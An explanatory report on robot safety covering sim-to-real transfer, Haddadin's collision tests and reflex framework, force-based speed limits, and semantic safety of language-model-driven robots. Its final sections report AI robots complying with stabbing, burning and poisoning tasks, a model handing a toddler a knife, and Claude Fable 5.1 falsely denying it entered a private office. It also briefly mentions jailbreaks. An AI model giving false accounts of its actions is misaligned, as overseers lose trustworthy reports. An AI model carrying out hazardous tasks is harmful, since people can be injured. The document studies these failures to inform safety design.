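Simulators are least dependable for contact between hard objects, where Haddadin's work is concentrated. A one-millimetre error in the simulated position of a hole could cause a stiffly held plug to jam, while an error of that size wouldn't affect a robot crossing a room. Friction is just as troublesome because it changes with dirt and wear. Developers often vary friction, weight and position at random during simulated training, so that the policy has to work across a range of conditions. This helps only if the real conditions fall within that range.

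Google's general model Gemini 4 Argon builds digital copies of real scenes and generates thousands of practice runs in them. 智东西 reports that the developers use these runs to supplement real demonstrations. Argon also analyzes videos of failed attempts to suggest what went wrong, and the developers test the proposed fixes in simulation and on real robots. A purely digital model thus does part of the learning from failure, but developers still need real robots to confirm that a fix works.

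Cardenas said that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real Mercedes line. That is encouraging, but he sells the robot, and the system he described had already received real demonstrations. Astra's results of 61% on the simulated humanoid and 41.2% on XDOF's real arms do not show how much performance is lost between simulation and reality, because the robots and tasks were different. Measuring that loss would require testing the same policy on the same task in both settings.

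Haddadin's remark that the physical world is never fully explored also applies to simulators, which contain only what people or data have put into them. He used simulated bodies in his study of how robots discover their own shape, so he is not opposed to simulation. But that task does not depend on contact, so the study does not show whether a robot can learn to insert a real plug by practicing with a simulated one.

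### Precision, speed and the thousandth of a second

Recent results on narrow, precise tasks lean towards tailored skills. eesel AI reports that Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded at precise insertion 89.6% of the time, using a two-fingered gripper on a Franka Duo, a robot from the company Haddadin founded. Most of the 28 tailored tactile skills had success rates at or near 100%. However, the tasks and clearances differed, and experts chose and set up each policy for the tactile robots.

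The gap may not last. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, and then a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds within three months. Odds can rise this much from a low base, so the increase does not mean that the tasks are solved. Astra's perfect score at fitting parts from the conveyor also suggests progress, but ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. The tactile robot that assembled a gripping mechanism succeeded in all 50 of its attempts.

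General models have a clearer lead when the hard part of a task is understanding the scene. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot that had to select the right object. Working from camera images, Astra succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 30% for a conventional control system. When it had to choose among ready-made movements from text descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time, even though the test was easier. This suggests that the Tactile Skills group, which plans to use language models to interpret users' requests, will need one that also handles images.

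Speed is a harder problem for language models. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on LLMs that operate robots, notes that such agents are slow between commands, because of their thinking time and the internet connection, and may be less reliable than established robotic systems. Haddadin's controller corrects the arm 1,000 times a second. A language model that pauses to think cannot respond to a jam that quickly, so a faster system has to run underneath it.

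Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra combined with π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, reached 48% on part of the RoboDojo manipulation benchmark. A tactile skill could serve as the lower-level controller in such a system. The general model would decide which cable goes where, and the skill would control the force as the plug goes in.

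## What acting in the physical world means for safety

A chatbot's mistake usually does no harm until a person acts on it, but a robot's mistake can break a finger immediately. A body also offers some protection, because a robot that senses contact can detect that it has hit someone and limit the harm. Most of Haddadin's safety research is about this kind of protection.

Haddadin listed safety among the obstacles to household robots in his Columbia interview but did not elaborate. His later remark about people setting boundaries was about scientific discovery. Two of his Munich colleagues were more direct in 2023. TUM's *Robotics must be safe* quotes Klaus Diepold, a professor of data processing, as saying that where safety is an issue "you cannot allow even one mistake to happen". In the same article, Alin Albu-Schäffer, who has written several papers with Haddadin, says that AI must interact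 with the physical world and that "just" talking is not enough. The article does not quote Haddadin.

No learning robot is likely to meet Diepold's standard. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and performs 99% of them as intended would still make 100 mistakes a day. Most of these might be as harmless as a dropped sock, but nobody can choose which mistakes will be harmless. Engineers therefore also have to make mistakes survivable, and Haddadin was working on that long before he gave talks about embodied AI.

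### Crash tests with a robot arm

*Collision Detection and Reaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2008) tested ways for a lightweight robot arm to detect and respond to collisions. The arm had no sensitive skin. Its software tracked the arm's momentum, p = M(q) q̇, where q̇ is the speed of the joints and M(q) describes how the arm's mass is distributed in its current posture. If the motors and gravity did not account for a change in momentum, something outside the arm was pushing on it.

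In *Requirements for Safe Robots*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009) tested how badly a robot arm could hurt someone in a collision. At the crash-test centre of ADAC, the German automobile club, they drove the 14-kilogram arm into a standard crash-test dummy at 0.2 to 2 metres per second. In the posture they chose, the arm struck like a mass of about 4 kilograms. All the injury measures for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the safest category used for cars. After further tests with heavier industrial robots, they concluded that a robot of any mass, moving at up to about 2 metres per second, does not seriously threaten a head that is free to move.

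The result is less surprising than it sounds, because car crash tests usually start at about 10 metres per second. The measures were also designed mainly to distinguish life-threatening injuries from lesser ones. Haddadin and colleagues acknowledged that robotics needed other measures for minor injuries. Results from blunt impacts also don't show how dangerous a robot holding a knife would be.

Clamping was much more dangerous. A head against a wall cannot move away, so it takes the robot's full force. Heavy robots were the worst, but even a light arm could become seriously dangerous in certain postures, such as when it is almost straight and has great leverage. Injury reports from an American car workers' union also showed the danger of clamping, as most of the injuries involved a trapped body part. Haddadin's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Robots: Approaching Asimov's 1st Law*, is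 named after Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being.

### How fast an arm may move

The force of a hard impact peaks within a few thousandths of a second. *Safe Robot Reflexes*, a 2025 paper by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues with Haddadin as last author, explains that the robot's control system cannot actively reduce this first force. Padding and a lighter arm help, but otherwise the robot must already be moving slowly enough to limit the force when it hits someone. The international specification ISO/TS 15066 sets force and pressure limits for different parts of the body, based on research into when people begin to feel pain.

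A simple model turns a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a mass with a spring on its surface. The energy of the collision is ½μv², where v is the speed of the robot relative to the body part and μ is their reduced mass. A spring of stiffness k, compressed until it pushes back with force F, stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest safe speed:

v = F / √(kμ), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

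F is the permitted force, m_H is the mass of the body part, and m_R is the robot's effective mass, which is how heavy the robot is in the direction of the impact.

Suppose a hand has a mass of 0.5 kilograms and a stiffness of 90,000 newtons per metre, and the permitted force is 200 newtons. These are round numbers for illustration, not limits from the specification. With a robot mass of 4 kilograms, as in the dummy tests, the reduced mass is 0.44 kilograms and the highest safe speed is 1 metre per second. An extremely heavy robot would lower the safe speed only to 0.94 metres per second, because it knocks the light hand aside. The results were similar in crash tests with a head that was free to move.

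If the hand is pressed against a table, it cannot move away, and the model has to treat it as infinitely heavy. The reduced mass is then the robot's full 4 kilograms, and the safe speed drops to 0.33 metres per second, or 0.07 for a robot with an effective mass of 100 kilograms. The real limit could be lower, since the model leaves out the motors, which may keep pushing after the impact.

This also helps explain why Haddadin and colleagues, in the 2009 paper, called the rules in the industrial standard of the time unnecessarily restrictive and too undifferentiated. The standard allowed people and robots to work together if the robot met one of three conditions: a speed of at most 0.25 metres per second, a power of at most 80 watts or a static force of at most 150 newtons. In the example, 0.25 metres per second is a quarter of the speed a free hand could tolerate from the light arm, but more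 than three times what a trapped hand could tolerate from the heavy one.

### Choosing the right reflex

After the first impact, a robot has time to react, usually by stopping. Haddadin calls this reaction "rather mindless" in TUM's *Why robots need reflexes*. A robot that only stopped when it touched a hot stove would leave its hand there, whereas a person would pull back without thinking. His group built a robot that withdrew its arm from hot or sharp objects in response to "artificial pain". He stressed that this "pain" was only a technical signal based on sensor data, and that robots are "tools and not living creatures".

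Stopping can be just as bad for a person. If a hand is caught between the arm and a table, a robot that freezes keeps the hand trapped. Vorndamme and colleagues note that most real injuries, and especially deaths, come from this later phase of a collision rather than the first blow. Yet an emergency stop is the only reaction that safety standards specify.

Their framework chooses a reaction according to what the robot is doing, what it is holding, the kind of collision, the state of the person and any dangerous objects nearby. After a free contact, stopping works well because the robot stays where it is and can resume its task. If a person's hand is trapped, a "zero-g" reflex is better. The motors supply only the torque needed to hold up the arm's weight (τ = τ_g), so the person can push the arm away as if it were floating. If the robot is carrying an open container, it can let its hand float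 while keeping the container upright. It can also pull back, but it might hit something behind it.

The group worked through a task in which an arm moves an open container of screws across a table next to a person. The person's hand may be free or trapped, and the robot may or may not be holding the container, which gives four situations. For each one, the group set limits on how the robot may react. For example, it may move no more than 10 centimetres from the point of contact and no faster than 0.25 metres per second. The group proposed ten candidate reflexes and a set of standard experiments to show which stay within the limits. If the robot has no safe reflex for a possible collision, it must halt before the collision happens.

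The framework assumes one robot, one person and one unexpected contact at a time. It also assumes that the robot can identify the kind of contact, which is harder to guarantee. To choose between stopping and floating, the robot must distinguish a free hand from a trapped one, and Vorndamme and colleagues concede that some situations will require perception beyond the state of the art. They also leave out injuries from a person's own reaction, such as jumping back and hitting a shelf. According to TUM's *Planning and Human-Robot Interaction*, Haddadin's Munich group has separately studied involuntary startle movements and the speeds and accelerations people find trustworthy.

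Haddadin wants robots to learn through interaction, but the reflexes in this framework are fixed in advance. Vorndamme and colleagues write that machine learning cannot yet be part of robot reflexes under current safety standards because it offers no safety guarantees. They suggest that a robot could later learn to choose among reflexes that have already passed the tests. This qualifies Haddadin's general position without contradicting it, since a robot that learned by trial and error how hard it can squeeze a hand could injure someone, and he describes the human reflex, too, as "built-in intelligence".

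Other engineers are still developing such reflexes. *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a system with five reflexes in a control loop that runs 1,000 times a second. Once the hazard is gone, a person can start the robot's recovery by pushing it with more than 10 newtons of force, without typing a command.

### Limits around a tactile skill

The Tactile Skills method has protections of this kind built in. By default, a skill ends with an error if any of these conditions becomes true:

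|f_ext| > f_max, or T_EE ∉ ROI, or t > t_max

The first is a limit on the measured outside force, f_ext. The second is a permitted region (ROI, for "region of interest") that the robot's hand, at position T_EE, must stay inside. The third is a time limit. The controller underneath adds collision detection, reflexes, virtual walls that the arm may not cross, and limits on how large its commands can be and how quickly they can change.

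Experts can also use the maximum forces and speeds from industrial standards to restrict the settings that the learning algorithm may try. This is a sensible way to combine learning with safety, since the robot can experiment freely within a range that people have already judged acceptable.

The protections depend on the numbers people choose. The force that a metal connector needs may be too much for a finger, and a skill that ends with an error does not by itself free a trapped hand. Johannsmeier and colleagues report success rates for completing tasks, so these rates do not show how well the protections work when a person gets in the way.

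### The wrong medicine, handed over gently

None of these measures would stop a robot from giving a patient the wrong medicine. It could hand over the pills slowly and softly, inside the permitted region and well below the force limit. Preventing this requires semantic safety, which means avoiding actions that are harmful because of what they mean in context.

Haddadin's projects are moving towards situations where physical safety matters. Faszination Forschung's *Munich School of Robotics and Machine Intelligence* (2019) reports that his Munich institute has been developing GARMI, a two-armed assistant meant to help elderly people get up, prepare food and clear the table. Johannsmeier and colleagues want to extend their robots' tactile skills to handing things to people and physically supporting them.

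Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoid robots make beds and carry coffee. One resident wants water for her pills, and in a caption someone orders a bath, "nice and toasty". A robot with perfect reflexes could still run a bath that scalds, or bring water to someone who has already taken that day's pills. In the scenario, the robot looks for hazards, generates possible outcomes and picks the safest plan. To do that, it has to know that old skin burns easily and that a double dose can be dangerous, which it can't learn from sensing in its joints.

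*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less on cybersecurity, standards and ethics. Cybersecurity is also relevant to physical safety, because an attacker who can give a robot instructions may be able to do harm without disabling its force limits.

Recent tests suggest that the models now controlling robots are not reliable at semantic safety. RoboHarm, a benchmark from September 2026, asked three AI systems operating real two-armed robots to perform five deliberately hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. Users therefore cannot count on a refusal, although the other 278 trials would not necessarily all have hurt someone,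 since a robot that does not refuse may still fail at the task.

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models from Anthropic in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when the researchers described the situations in text, but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the numbers are not estimates of how often this would happen in a real home.

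This study is some of the best evidence for a cautious version of Haddadin's view. A model can learn from text that toddlers should not have knives and still fail to apply it when it has to act. But the main problem was understanding the scene, which better vision or more practice in simulation might fix. The study supports testing AI in a body, real or simulated, more than it supports learning by touch.

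### Whether semantic safety needs foundation models

A robot with a narrow job can manage without a foundation model. A hospital robot could scan the barcode on a medicine and compare it with the prescription, and a thermostat could cap the temperature of a bath. Such checks are simple and easy to test, but they work only for dangers that somebody has thought of. A home contains too many combinations of people, objects and requests to list.

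For open-ended work, foundation models are the most practical source of the general knowledge a robot needs. Learning from its own results works well when a robot is inserting a plug, but people could be harmed if it learned which medicines are dangerous together that way. For semantic safety, recorded human knowledge therefore has a clear advantage over a robot's own experience. This fits Haddadin's claim that "many" physical skills need practice, since knowing what not to hand to a child is not a physical skill.

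Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, turned some of this recorded knowledge into a test called ASIMOV, using real scenes and hospital reports of human injuries. They also generated "constitutions", sets of rules in ordinary language for a robot's behaviour. They report that the best generated constitution reached an alignment rate of 84.3%, better than human-written rules or no rules. Almost one case in six was still wrong by the benchmark's standard. Newer models may do better, but the Claude experiments show that good answers in text do not guarantee good behaviour in a robot.

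A foundation model also has its own weaknesses. The preprint of *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* mentions hallucinations, where a model makes things up, and jailbreaks, where a user tricks it into ignoring its rules. The Tactile Skills group could run into both if it uses language models to turn spoken requests into robot tasks. A force ceiling would still limit how hard the robot pushes, but it would not stop the model from choosing the wrong bottle.

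The Oxford Martin School article *AI robots can go rogue* argues that robots need safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, such as protected zones around people. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* treats semantic, physical and operational safety as layers, none of which is a perfect barrier. Haddadin's robot reflexes and virtual walls fit this approach because they can work even if a language model has misunderstood the request. For the most serious known dangers, such as those involving medicines, a separate barcode check could provide a semantic safeguard that also works when the model is wrong.

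The layers cannot be entirely separate, though. The framework of Vorndamme and colleagues needs information about whether the robot is holding hot coffee or whether a person has room to step back in order to choose a reflex. A foundation model might supply this information, but it would have to do so in advance because it is too slow to take part in the reflex.

In 62 of 100 runs in the Claude experiments, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. Contact sensors do not stop a robot from giving a false account of what it did. No statement by Haddadin on deception by AI, misaligned goals or loss of control over AI has turned up in his interviews with Columbia, MBZUAI and TUM, and his view on these risks is unknown. When he told Faszination Forschung in 2019 that "We needn't be afraid", he was talking about robots taking over tedious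 and dangerous work. He also said it was up to people to use the technology responsibly, which concerns how people use robots, not what an AI system might try to do by itself.
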